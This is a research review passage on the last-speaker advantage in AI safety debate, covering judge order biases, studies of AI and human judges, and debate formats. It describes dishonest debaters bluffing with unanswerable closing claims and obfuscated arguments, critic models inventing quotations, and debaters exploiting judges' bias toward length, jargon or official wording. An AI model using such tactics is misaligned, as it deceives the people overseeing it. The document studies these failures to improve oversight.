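The advantage also disappears if every argument is independent evidence. Kovařík and Carey's judge then adds up the strength of the arguments in log odds. Each debater reveals its strongest points, and the total is the same whoever goes first. The belief-adjustment model also gives each argument a fixed value, but it still predicts an advantage for the last speaker because its judge reacts to order. In the sea wall example, the last speaker has an advantage because the value of one fact depends on another.

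### A judge who discounts unanswered claims

Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores that debaters select evidence to help their own side. Real judges may be more suspicious, but that would not help much in the sea wall example. B would mention the river whether or not the town had a pumping station, so the judge can't infer anything about the pumping station from B's choice and needs A's reply to learn about it.

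Suspicion is more useful when the closing claim may be false. Suppose the judge initially thinks B's claim about matching funds is equally likely to be true or false, and that B would always make the claim if it were true and half the time if it were false. Suppose also that A, given a turn to reply, would expose a false claim 80 percent of the time and never dispute a true one. Hearing the claim should raise the judge's belief that it is true from 0.5 to 0.67. If A then had a turn and did not object, that belief should rise to 0.91.

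A judge who treats A's silence after the final turn as agreement would reach a belief of 0.91 when only 0.67 is justified. If B would make the claim every time because no one can answer it, the judge learns nothing from it and should stay at 0.5.

However, a judge who ignores every new closing claim will also ignore the true ones. In the one-round debate, reducing the pull of B's closing turn by 25 percent removes the gain from the rebuttal. Reducing it by 42 percent returns the judge to 0.5, and any larger discount favours A. A uniform discount penalises B equally for exposing a real error and for bluffing.

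### Honest and dishonest closing debaters

The payoff in Corollary 11 is the same for honest and dishonest debaters, but the effect on accuracy differs. In the sea wall example, the judge ends 0.09 from the truth when A speaks last and 0.90 from it when B does.

The three sources of advantage probably differ in whom they help. Reading order should help honest and dishonest debaters equally. Seeing the opponent's argument should help an honest debater more, if lies are easier to refute than to tell. The debater who speaks last can look for a false step in the opponent's case, but an honest case may not contain one.

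Speaking last without facing a reply should help a dishonest debater more than an honest one, because the dishonest debater can use that turn for claims that a reply would have exposed, while the honest one can make only true claims in any turn. Win rates in the two speaking orders can't show which kind of debater benefits more, because when one debater is honest and the other is not, the honest one's gain from moving second equals the dishonest one's loss from moving first.

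Giving A another turn may not be enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater can use to force a draw because the opponent cannot identify the flaw and so effectively cannot rebut the argument in any turn.

Recent theory tries to solve this by restricting what debaters can do. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob either shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors or picks one of the smaller claims to examine. They repeat this until a human can judge the remaining claim directly. With his last move, Bob therefore chooses what the judge should check, so he doesn't need to persuade the judge with a closing speech.

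For example, Alice might say that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when she only needs a majority. If a majority doesn't support it, Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If she instead relied on 50 papers out of 99, a single error could remove her majority, and Bob would win by pointing it out.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is each one's best choice whatever the other does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents an earlier protocol with a weaker guarantee. It defines success as correct answers to almost all questions in every equilibrium of the game, and Li and colleagues note that Bob's winning strategy there may depend on how Alice chooses to lie.

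But the new protocol may need many runs, because with those odds at each of three levels, a single run might catch a lie only 1 time in 64. The protocol also assumes that the human judges the final claim correctly. To use it for the flood grant debate, someone would first have to find a way to break the question of how much risk the residents should accept into claims that a person could settle one at a time.

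Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give one debater the last reply in every debate. They call a judge valid if the other debater, when correct, has arguments that will win that judge over against every possible reply. With a valid judge, a correct debater who argues well therefore wins even without the last word. A judge who believes a bluff that the other debater can't answer isn't valid.

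They also show that a few wrong verdicts in training can cause disproportionately many mistakes. On some problems, if a learner would make d mistakes before finding the right answers with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. This worst-case result covers any kind of judging error, so it doesn't show how much damage a last-speaker advantage would cause, but it suggests that even a low rate of such errors may be harmful.

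### When to expect a rebuttal advantage

B should gain most from a final rebuttal when B can make new claims the judge can't check and the judge doesn't consider how A might have replied. The sides also need to be fairly even. If the opening turn has a pull of 0.3 and the closing turn 0.4, speaking order decides the winner for starting beliefs between 0.24 and 0.76. If both turns have a pull of 0.3, that range narrows to 0.41 to 0.59. But against a closing pull of 0.4, an opening argument with a pull above 0.67 would still win if the judge started undecided.

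The rebuttal advantage should be small if B's last turn can only address points already in the debate, or if the judge can check B's quotations. A can also reduce the advantage by answering objections in advance, but that uses up space and may tell the judge about a problem that B would never have mentioned.

The debates in Liu and colleagues met one of these conditions by barring new evidence from the rebuttals. Human judges identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This favors the opening debater, whereas Hogarth and Einhorn's grid predicts recency for a short series of complex arguments, even when judges give only one verdict.

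However, the researchers used only four stories and kept the speaking order the same within each, so two difficult stories could explain the gap. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29 percent for one story to 72 percent for another. The researchers also didn't test a version that allowed new evidence in the rebuttals, so we can't tell whether the ban removed an advantage the closing debater would otherwise have had.

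Speaking last also helps less when no separate judge decides after the final speech. In the majority-vote debates in *When Order Matters*, speaking last put the strong agent at a disadvantage, which shrank as its lead in ability over the other agents grew. An agent that speaks last has read the most, but it has fewer chances to influence the agents that have already spoken.

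## Do AI judges favour the debater who speaks last?

In two experiments, one with AI debaters and one with human debaters, AI judges picked the closing debater more often than the opening one. The closing debaters may also have had the easier side to argue, so neither result isolates the effect of speaking order.

### An AI judge on questions without correct answers

For their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues collected 300 subjective questions: 50 moral dilemmas from cognitive science research, 200 scenarios with two possible actions, and 50 contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Some of the scenarios are fairly easy, such as one that asks whether a judge in a criminal trial should take a bribe.

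The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced. Before the debates, the researchers asked each model for its own view on every question several times, in different words. They dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 questions.

In the sequential debates, each side had three turns of about 200 words. A fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then read the transcript, explained its reasoning and gave one verdict. Each pair of models debated each question twice, with each model opening once. This produced 290 debates for each of the six pairings, or 1,740 in total.

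If speaking position made no difference, the closing debater would win about 145 of the 290 debates in a pairing. A count of 163, or 56 percent, would be significant by the usual standard. In five of the six pairings, the closing debater won well more debates than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, in which o3 won 76 percent of the debates. This is not surprising, because speaking last should matter less when one debater is much stronger.

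The significance test assumes 290 independent results, but each question appears twice in a pairing. If the same position won both debates on every question, there would be only 145 independent results, and the closing debater would need to win about 59 percent of the debates for the result to be significant. Carro and colleagues describe the counts as highly significant, so most would probably pass this stricter test too. The closing debaters won more often, but it is less clear why.

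### Which side the opening debater chose

The opening debater chose a stance and the closing debater had to defend the other one, so sides were not assigned at random. Before choosing, the opening debater read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the debater's own view. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, read about a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. Haiku, the actual judge, never received these descriptions and was told to be objective.

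The study tested whether debaters would adapt their stance to a description of the judge. The models tended to choose the stance that suited the described judge over the one they had favoured before, but they rarely changed sides when they had no description. Many opening debaters therefore defended a stance they would otherwise have rejected, even though the actual judge did not particularly favour it.

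Suppose two models both say that the judge in the criminal trial should refuse the bribe, and the description is of someone who admires people who take what they can get. The first model opens and chooses to defend taking the bribe, so the second argues for refusing it. When they repeat the debate, the second model opens and also chooses to defend taking the bribe, so the first argues for refusing. Each model has now opened once and defended each stance once, but the argument for refusing came last both times. If Haiku tends to side against bribery, the closing debater wins both debates even if speaking order has no effect.

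Carro and colleagues say that their procedure prevents the assignment of sides from causing an imbalance. Having each model open once removes any advantage from one model being stronger. It removes the advantage of an easier stance only if the two opening debaters choose opposite stances, so that each stance is argued last once.

The published totals show that the opening debaters must often have chosen the same stance. The same two models debate a question twice, swapping positions for the second debate, so if each model wins once, the same position has won both times. Carro and colleagues count 358 pairs of debates in which one model won both. If this figure covers all six pairings of models, the same position won twice in the other 512 of the 870 pairs of debates.

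On average, Haiku chose the same stance in 85.9 percent of the 12 sequential debates on a question, so it departed from its more frequent choice in about 245 of the 1,740 debates. When the two opening debaters choose opposite stances, the same speaking position can win twice only if Haiku changes its choice between the debates. This can have happened in at most 245 pairs. In the other 267 or more pairs where the same position won twice, both opening debaters must have defended the same stance. Repeating the debate therefore did not separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of the stance in at least 31 percent of all pairs. If the 358 pairs come from only the five pairings in which one model did significantly better than the other, the minimum falls from 267 pairs to 122.

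These totals can't show whether the opening debaters chose the stance that Haiku liked less, but other results suggest they did. In the simultaneous debates, both models argued both sides, and Haiku judged each debate with the arguments in both orders. The debaters earned lower ratings when they argued against their own earlier views. Carro and colleagues conclude that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. Another possible explanation is that Haiku shared most of the debaters' moral views. Either way, an opening debater that abandoned its own view to suit the described judge was choosing the weaker position.

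A modest imbalance in how often each debater defends the stance Haiku favours would produce a significant result. Suppose order has no effect and Haiku sides with its favoured stance in 85.9 percent of debates. The closing debater then wins 56 percent of debates if it defends that stance in 58 percent of them, and 64 percent if it does so in 70 percent.

Haiku's consistency also limits how large a true order effect could have been. If each stance had spoken last in half of the debates on each question, the last speaker could have won at most 64 percent overall, and only if every departure from Haiku's usual choice had favoured that speaker. Some departures must have had other causes, such as a stronger debater or random variation in Haiku's output. This limit doesn't apply to questions on which the same stance always opened, because a judge that always sided with the last speaker would then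 appear perfectly consistent.

The description of the judge may have affected the arguments as well as the choice of side. Both debaters were told to persuade the person described, so the opening debater was writing for someone who already agreed and the closing debater for someone who did not. An argument written for a vigilante may have put Haiku off, and one written for a sceptic may have been more careful. The first-turn instructions also differed slightly, as only the opening debater was told to leave out a concluding summary.

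The researchers' released data include pairs of debates in which the two opening debaters chose opposite stances. Each model in such a pair defends the same stance twice, once speaking first and once speaking last, so neither the model nor the stance can explain a difference between the results. An advantage for the closing debater in these pairs would be much better evidence that judges favour the last speaker than the overall counts are, although it would not separate recency from the rebuttal advantage.

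### Why accuracy can hide a last-speaker advantage

Kenton and colleagues assigned the debaters' sides in their 2024 experiments, so their comparison of sequential and simultaneous debates avoids this problem. They found no significant difference in judge accuracy and took this as a sign that the second debater's extra chance to reply is unimportant. But even a considerable bias towards the last speaker may barely change accuracy.

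Suppose a judge forms an overall impression of how much better the correct side's case is, and picks that side if the impression is positive. In a simple model, the impression is

X = d + b + ε if the correct side speaks last

X = d − b + ε if the correct side speaks first

where

- d is the signal strength, meaning how much better the correct side's case is on average;
- b is the judge's bias towards the last speaker;
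- ε is random noise with a standard normal distribution.

The judge is then right with probability Φ(d + b) when the correct side speaks last and Φ(d − b) when it speaks first, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

With a signal strength of 1 and a bias of 0.3, the judge is right 90.3 percent of the time when the correct side speaks last and 75.8 percent when it speaks first. If the correct side speaks last in half of the debates, overall accuracy is 83.1 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for a judge without the bias. The last speaker wins 90.3 percent of debates when it is right and 24.2 percent when it is wrong, or 57.3 percent overall.

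The next table keeps the bias at 0.3 and changes the signal strength.

| Signal strength | Accuracy without bias | Accuracy with bias | Closing debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 83.1% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 97.2% | 51.7% |

The bias adds almost as many correct verdicts as it removes. When the bias is small, the closing debater's gain grows in proportion to it, while the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the bias. At a signal strength of 1, doubling the bias from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the closing debater's gain, bringing their win rate to 64.5 percent, and roughly quadruples the loss of accuracy, bringing accuracy down to 80.0 percent.

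A study that compares accuracy therefore needs far more debates than one that counts wins by position. In this model, with a signal strength of 1 and a bias of 0.3, researchers would need about 370 debates for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the closing debater wins more than half. They would need about 18,700 debates in each format to have the same chance of detecting the fall in accuracy. Using the same questions in both formats would reduce this number, but not below about 5,000. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, 1,152 in total, so they could easily have missed a bias of this size.

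Their comparison could also miss recency because Alice's argument always came before Bob's. A judge with a recency bias would favour Bob in simultaneous debates too, so the comparison would cancel out most of that bias. The remaining difference would mainly reflect the benefit to Bob of seeing Alice's argument before replying.

The table also suggests why speaking order might have mattered more in Carro and colleagues' debates. Kenton and colleagues used questions with correct answers, and many such questions give one side a clear advantage. On a subjective question with good arguments on both sides, the signal may be close to zero, which is when the same bias most affects who wins. The two studies don't contradict each other, though their results could also differ because of their judges and debaters.

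Balancing the speaking order also hides its effect in other averages, such as persuasiveness ratings. Carro and colleagues rated each model's persuasiveness, and o3 scored 107.6 in sequential debates and 110.7 in simultaneous ones. Since each model opened as often as it closed, an advantage for the closing debater would help and hurt every model about equally. A model's ratings in the two formats can therefore be nearly the same even if speaking order changes many individual verdicts.

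### Position bias in AI judges

Researchers had found that position affects AI judges before they studied the effect of speaking last. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported that their AI judges favoured answers in certain positions. The bias was much stronger in GPT-3.5-Turbo than in the more capable GPT-4-Turbo, which had about the same bias as human judges. The researchers recommended showing each debate to the judge twice, with the order swapped the second time.

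Kenton and colleagues checked this by recording whether the judge picked the first or the second answer. The correct answer appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would have picked each about half the time. Many judges favoured one position, more so in debates than when they answered alone or questioned a single adviser. Running new debates with the answers in the opposite order did not significantly change accuracy or reduce the average bias.

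They conclude that randomising the order is enough and that there is no need to run both orders. This is reasonable for measuring average accuracy, since the model above predicts only a small loss. However, randomising doesn't make any single verdict less dependent on the order used in that debate.

"Position" can also refer to several things at once, including which answer the prompt lists first, how each debater is labelled and whose speech ends the transcript. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tried to separate these. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written debates of three to five rounds between people on debate.org and asked who had won. They counted the side that the site's audience had voted for as the correct answer.

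GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last, even when the researchers kept the order of the sides' names fixed. They tested this on debates in which the audience had voted for the opening and closing sides equally often. By their count, GPT-3.5 picked the closing side in 63 to 67 percent of its verdicts, depending on how the sides were labelled. It also tended to pick whichever side the final question in the prompt named second, regardless of the debate, and it favoured the label B over A and −1 over 1.

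The labels given to the two sides could affect the verdict more than speaking last did. When 1 stood for the side in favour of the proposition and −1 for the side against, GPT-3.5 picked the side against 409 times and the side in favour 238 times, even though the side in favour spoke last in all of these debates. If an experimenter always gave the last speaker the same label, this kind of judge's preference for the label could be mistaken for an effect of speaking order.

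The figure of 63 to 67 percent probably overstates GPT-3.5's bias. In a larger collection of these debates, the side that spoke last won the audience's vote 67.5 percent of the time. Closing sides may therefore have had the better case more often, perhaps because of their final rebuttal. Audience votes are an imperfect measure of quality, so choosing equal numbers of debates that the closing side won and lost doesn't make the two sides equally good. Some closing sides that lost the vote will have argued better than their opponents. An unbiased judge would pick them, and could therefore pick closing sides more than half the time.

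After the question, a sentence in Haiku's prompt stated the opening debater's stance and then the closing debater's. If Haiku, like GPT-3.5, favours whichever side the prompt names second, part of the closing debater's advantage could come from that sentence. Researchers could check this by reversing the order of the two stances in the sentence and leaving the transcript unchanged. The two models may not behave alike, though, and Liu, Liu and He warn that later models may not have the biases they found.

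### Does a language model have a belief to adjust?

In the belief-adjustment model, earlier arguments affect the verdict only through the judge's current belief. An AI judge of the flood grant debate would usually receive the whole transcript at once. It could still refer to A's first argument when writing its verdict, so it would not need to update a belief after each argument.

Most language models use causal masking, which means they interpret each word using only the words before it. The model's representation of debater B's reply therefore depends on debater A's opening speech, but its representation of A's speech is the same whatever B says. This resembles the asymmetry between an anchor and an adjustment in the belief-adjustment model.

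*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that primacy, anchoring and sensitivity to order follow mathematically from causal masking, and that removing these biases exactly would take computation that grows factorially with the number of items. A debate with six turns has 720 possible orders, nearly all of which would put replies before the arguments they answer. In two experiments with 464 people, the effect of an anchor's position was within the range the paper's formal model had predicted. But people with more working memory showed less bias, and working memory probably doesn't limit a language model that has the whole transcript in its context. People and AI judges could therefore share a bias for different reasons.

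The mathematical result is also hard to apply to debates. Haiku and GPT-3.5 both favoured the closing debater, whereas primacy would favour the opening one. Either something else outweighed primacy or the closing debaters had better arguments.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) suggests that primacy and recency in language models have separate causes. In one experiment, researchers trained models to recall lists. A model that processed the list strictly in order showed strong primacy, recalling the first items almost perfectly, but T5, which can use later words when it interprets earlier ones, did not. The researchers link recency to training data in which models often need information that appeared shortly before.

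An AI judge might favour the last speech because recent text was usually the most useful during training. The contrast assumption predicts that B's closing speech will have more effect after a persuasive speech by A, but a general tendency to use recent text need not depend on how persuasive A was. However, recalling a list differs from judging an argument, and a judge could remember the last speech best without finding it convincing.

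An experiment with conflicting documents comes closer to judging. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave a Gemma 4 model two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" for a way of managing projects, and the model had to choose one. Fitch varied which text came first and which word each recommended, so that the model's general preference for a word would cancel out.

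The model favoured the first text in all ten versions of the test, but the effect varied about fivefold with the wording. If the choice were otherwise even, the first text would have a 54 percent chance of being chosen under the weakest effect and a 71 percent chance under the strongest. The effect was larger when the two texts were identical except for the recommended word. When the texts presented their recommendations as official guidelines or recent updates, this framing influenced the choice about four times as much as order did.

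Debate speeches differ in wording and usually contain more than a bare recommendation. Fitch's results suggest that reading order alone would have a fairly small effect in such speeches, and that a debater could gain more by sounding official than by choosing when to speak. The test used only 13 pairs of words and one model, so it is weak evidence of how other models would judge a debate.

### How well the results fit the prediction grid

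If each turn counts as one item, Carro and colleagues' debates are short series of mixed evidence with a single verdict at the end. The items are probably complex, since each is a 200-word turn about a moral dilemma. Hogarth and Einhorn's grid predicts recency for this combination, and the debaters who spoke last did win more often. Fitch's test also has a single response, but its two items are much simpler. The grid predicts primacy in that case, and Fitch found it.

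The two tests don't establish that complexity affects AI judges in the same way as people, because they used different models (Haiku and Gemma 4) and differed in much more than complexity. Fitch's texts were fixed in advance, whereas Carro and colleagues' closing debaters also had the rebuttal advantage.

It is also unclear how to classify these debates. They could count as long series if each claim is an item, and the question about the bribe may be simple enough for the grid to predict primacy even in a short series. An advantage for the closing debater fits only some of these classifications, and the researchers did not set out to test any of them.

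Haiku's response mode is also uncertain. It gave only one verdict, but it had to explain its reasoning first and may have assessed the speeches one by one, as a step-by-step judge does. Kenton and colleagues found that asking AI judges to reason before answering either lowered their accuracy or made no significant difference, but accuracy is a poor guide to whether reasoning changes the effect of speaking order.

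Haiku's choices at least rule out the simplest version of the step-by-step rule, in which the judge responds strongly to every turn. With a constant pull of 0.3, the closing debater would always win between evenly matched sides, so neither model could win both debates in a pair. In 358 pairs, one model won both. Unequal debaters or stances could explain some of these results, but a weaker pull would explain them more easily. Haiku may also have had a definite view of most questions before reading the arguments. The end-of-sequence rule would then predict no order effect, and the closing debaters' extra wins would have to come from better arguments or the easier stance.

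The human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates showed the opposite tendency. Differences between the stories might explain this, as the choice of stance might explain Haiku's result.

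## Which debate formats reduce the advantage, and how could the predictions be tested?

The designer of a debate decides who opens, what each debater can read before writing, and whether anyone can answer the last turn. The table shows how seven formats affect the three sources of a last-speaker advantage.

| Format | Reading order | Seeing the opponent's argument | Immunity from reply | Main cost |
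|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random opener | Averages out over many debates | Averages out | Averages out | Each verdict still depends on the order |
| Every debate in both orders | Cancels within each pair | Cancels | Cancels | Twice as many debates and verdicts |
| Simultaneous turns, reading order swapped | Cancels within each pair | Equal for both | Equal for both | No replies within a round |
| No new claims in the closing turn | Remains | Remains | Shrinks | Blocks some true corrections |
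| Final reply for the opener | Passes to the opener | Passes to the opener | Passes to the opener | An extra turn that nobody answers |
| Mirrored order | Shrinks and changes sides | Changes sides | Changes sides | One debater speaks twice in a row |
| One verdict at the end | Probably shrinks for people | Remains | Remains | No record of how the judge's belief moved |

### A random opener

If a coin toss decides the speaking order before each debate, each side speaks last about half the time over many debates, so neither side has an advantage on average. Kovařík and Carey do not regard the unfairness of speaking last as a direct concern, because designers can easily randomise the order or make the turns simultaneous.

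But each verdict still depends on the toss. Suppose two debaters are equally good and the judge picks the closing one 60 percent of the time. If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, each debater's average reward is 0.5, as it should be, but in any one debate its expected reward is 0.6 if it closes and 0.4 if it doesn't. When these verdicts serve as training rewards, part of each reward reflects the toss rather than what the debater wrote.

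Asking the judge several times does not solve this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, sampling it eight times per debate and using the share of votes as the reward. This reduces the judge's random variation, but all eight votes concern the same transcript with the same last speaker. In the coin-toss example, a reward based on eight votes has a standard deviation of 0.20, and extra votes cannot bring it below 0.10. Splitting the eight votes between two debates, one in each order, lowers it to about 0.17, and extra votes would keep lowering it.

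The noise may matter less in some kinds of training. Kenton and colleagues had the model write several alternative responses at the same point in a debate. These responses share a speaking position, so if the training algorithm scores them against each other, the effect of position largely cancels. The debater can still learn to exploit the last turn, though.

### Both orders

Running every debate in both orders lets each side speak first once and second once, so the result no longer depends on which side happened to be assigned to go first. The second version of a sequential debate has to be written from scratch, as Carro and colleagues did in 2025, because replies make no sense before the arguments they answer.

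The new debate will contain different arguments, because a debater has to guess what its opponent will say when it opens but can respond directly when it closes. *When Order Matters* describes its comparison of two speaking orders as measuring a total effect, which includes later changes in what the agents say. A single pair of debates also reflects chance differences in the writing, so researchers need many pairs to estimate the effect of position. Even then, the estimate combines recency with the rebuttal advantage.

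Judging each debate in both speaking orders doubles the judging work, and Kenton and colleagues concluded in 2024 that randomising the order was enough for measuring average accuracy. The case for judging both orders is stronger when someone will act on the verdict of an individual debate. If the two verdicts disagree, each side could receive half the reward.

An even split is fair to the debaters but can still be wrong. In the earlier example with deep piles and a pumping station, the judge's final beliefs from the two speaking orders average about 0.5, although the wall will work.

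### Simultaneous turns

When the debaters write their turns simultaneously, the judge can read the same texts in both orders. Any consistent difference between the two readings is then an effect of presentation order.

Simultaneous turns make the exchange less thorough. In three rounds, debaters can answer only four of the six turns, compared with five when they speak in sequence. A dishonest debater also gets an unanswered final turn in every debate, compared with half of debates when they speak in sequence and the opener is chosen at random.

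Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns for their October 2026 study because their 2025 experiments had suggested that sequential turns favour the second speaker. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Swapping the order of the arguments within each round produced 200 debates in total.

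The study collected 507 human judgments in five conditions:

- a single AI adviser argued for one statement;
- judges read a debate about the statement they had to assess;
- judges read a debate about a related statement;
- judges read a debate and then discussed it with other people;
- judges read a debate and then discussed it with two AI models.

In each condition, about half the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Judges who read a debate about the statement itself improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent accuracy, as mentioned earlier. Judges who heard from a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not a significant change.

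This study shows that people can learn from a debate format in which neither side gets the last reply. It had no sequential debates to compare with the simultaneous ones, so it does not test whether people would have learned less if the debaters had alternated turns and one side had replied last.

It is also too small to show much about reading order. The percentages in the main debate condition correspond to 92 judges. With that many judges, the argument read second would have to win about 65 percent of the time for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting its advantage.

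### Changing the last turn

A ban on new claims in the closing turn stops late surprises like B's matching grant, but it also stops some honest corrections, since B may need a new fact to expose a false figure in A's last turn. Someone also has to decide what counts as new. Liu and colleagues let their debaters develop interpretations of evidence already presented, and a clever reinterpretation can be as hard to answer as a new fact.

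Such a ban restricts what the last speaker can say, but not how it says it. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a bias in the judge, for example by adding needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. Together, these changes moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Only 30 percent of the judges who read a manipulated debate could identify which side had been rewritten.

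The opposite approach lets the opener answer. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one copy of a model solved a mathematics problem and another argued that the solution was wrong. In a longer version, the solver then replied to the critic. In preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge, the researchers found no benefit from this reply. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the reply kept verdicts closer to the correct answers during training and made the solver more accurate.

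In transcripts of debates where the solver could not reply, the critic facing the weakened judge often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The critic behaved much the same when the solver could reply, and the solver responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The extra turn seems to have helped the judge without making either debater more honest.

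A full-length reply also overcorrects for reading order. If the judge's belief starts at 0.5 and each turn has a pull of 0.3, the order A-B leaves it at 0.455, and a full reply from A raises it to 0.619. A reply with a pull of only 0.083 would return it to 0.5. The opener's final reply should therefore be much weaker than an ordinary turn, and a designer could try to weaken it with a tight word limit.

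When the critic spoke last and had no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for longer answers, though speaking last may also have helped the critic. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from dominating, but sometimes left it too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

### Mirrored order

In a mirrored debate, the debaters swap speaking order in the second round, so A-B-A-B becomes A-B-B-A. If the judge's belief in A's position starts at 0.5 and the pulls are 0.3, it changes as follows:

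| Order | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | After turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-A-B | 0.65 | 0.455 | 0.619 | 0.433 |
| A-B-B-A | 0.65 | 0.455 | 0.319 | 0.523 |

In the alternating debate, the final belief is 0.067 below the starting belief, which favours B. In the mirrored debate, it is 0.023 above the starting belief, which favours A. Mirroring therefore reduces the advantage by about two thirds and shifts it to A, who now speaks last.

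For a constant pull x, exchanging the two debaters' places changes the final belief by

x²[1 + (1 − x)²] in the alternating order

x³(2 − x) in the mirrored order

With a pull of 0.3, these are 0.134 and 0.046. With a pull of 0.13, the estimate from Qiao and Lagnado's criminal case, they are 0.030 and 0.004. Mirroring removes a larger share of the order effect when judges react less to each turn, but those judges show small order effects even without it.

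Carro and colleagues used the same idea in 2026 when panels of AI judges discussed a debate. The judges wrote their comments simultaneously. The researchers presented the comments in one order in the first round and in reverse in the second, so that every judge had the same average position. They cited Hogarth and Einhorn's work on order effects as a reason for doing this. Reversing the order would cancel the effect completely if each later position added the same amount of influence. In the belief-adjustment model, however, the four turns have final weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.30. The gaps widen towards the end, so the last speaker keeps some advantage.

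Mirroring the speaking order from one round to the next leaves more of the advantage in place when the number of rounds is odd. In three rounds, the order A-B-B-A-A-B gives B a gain of 0.068, compared with 0.156 when the debaters alternate. If only the latest turn carries extra weight, as in Schlottmann's experiments with children, mirroring changes who benefits but does not reduce the advantage.

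Mirroring doesn't shrink the rebuttal advantage either. B's second turn comes straight after its first, so B has nothing new to answer. A can then respond to both of B's turns without facing a reply. Mirroring therefore suits fixed or simultaneous arguments better than live replies.

### Asking for judgments

Most of the response-mode experiments suggest that asking human judges for a single verdict at the end is an easy way to reduce recency. But it doesn't help when a bluff goes unanswered. It also means that the designer can't see whether the judge's opinion has settled, and debaters can't respond to the judge's doubts.

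Requiring a judgment after every turn probably increases recency, but it shows how far each turn moved the judge. One compromise is to give the same transcript to two groups of people. The first group gives only a final verdict, which decides the winner. The second reports a probability after every turn, which can reveal a large swing at the end without affecting the verdict.

Withholding these questions gives less control over an AI judge, which may assess the speeches one at a time anyway.

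### Order reversal as a check

When a question has no answer key, as with the flood grant, anyone can still rerun the debate with the other side opening. If the judge chooses buy-outs when B closes and the wall when A closes, the debate has not settled the question.

This check follows Kovařík and Carey's heuristic that a large difference between the two orders is a warning sign. They note that in realistic debates, anchoring or framing might instead favour the first speaker, so the check should look for a difference in either direction.

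A judge can be confident in a verdict that depends on speaking order, so a confident verdict doesn't remove the need to run the debate in both orders. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of facts hold, and the judge thinks each fact is unlikely. Each time a debater reveals another fact that holds, the judge switches answers and is again nearly certain, because it expects no more such facts. The last speaker can reveal one more or mention something irrelevant, whichever suits its side. The judge would therefore end up confident in either order, but with opposite verdicts.

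A verdict that is the same in both speaking orders can still be wrong, because the check rules out only errors caused by the order. A judge who dislikes public spending might reject the wall in both orders, and two debaters who overlook the same risk will overlook it regardless of who speaks first. In the earlier example with eleven necessary facts, the judge was equally wrong in either order.

When swapping the speaking order changes the winner, whether the change favors the first or last speaker matters more than how often it happens. Suppose one side wins 90 percent of the time when it speaks last and 70 percent when it speaks first, with independent verdicts. Two debates in opposite orders produce different winners 34 percent of the time. But two debates in the same order produce different winners 30 percent of the time on average, by chance, so the order effect is barely visible in the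 overall rate of disagreement. When debates in opposite orders do produce different winners, the last speaker wins both 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if order had no effect.

The effect of speaking order can also depend on when attitudes are measured. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Early in the debates, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a neutral or an opinionated agent had opened. An order effect that appears early in a debate may therefore disappear by the end. No judge chose a winner, so the study doesn't show that a verdict would have been unaffected by speaking order.

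### An experiment to test the predictions

None of the AI debate experiments described so far varied response mode, length and complexity together. An experiment could do so with two levels of each factor:

- **Response mode:** the judge gives a probability after every turn, or only a verdict at the end.
- **Number of rounds:** three rounds (6 turns) or nine rounds (18 turns), so that the series are clearly short and long if each turn counts as one item.
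- **Argument complexity:** each turn makes one point that a newcomer can grasp at once, or one that requires several linked steps.
- **Turn style:** the debaters write sequentially or simultaneously.

This gives 16 combinations, which the researchers would run with human judges and again with AI judges. They would measure the closing debater's win rate. In simultaneous debates, the "closing" debater is the one whose argument the judge reads second in each round.

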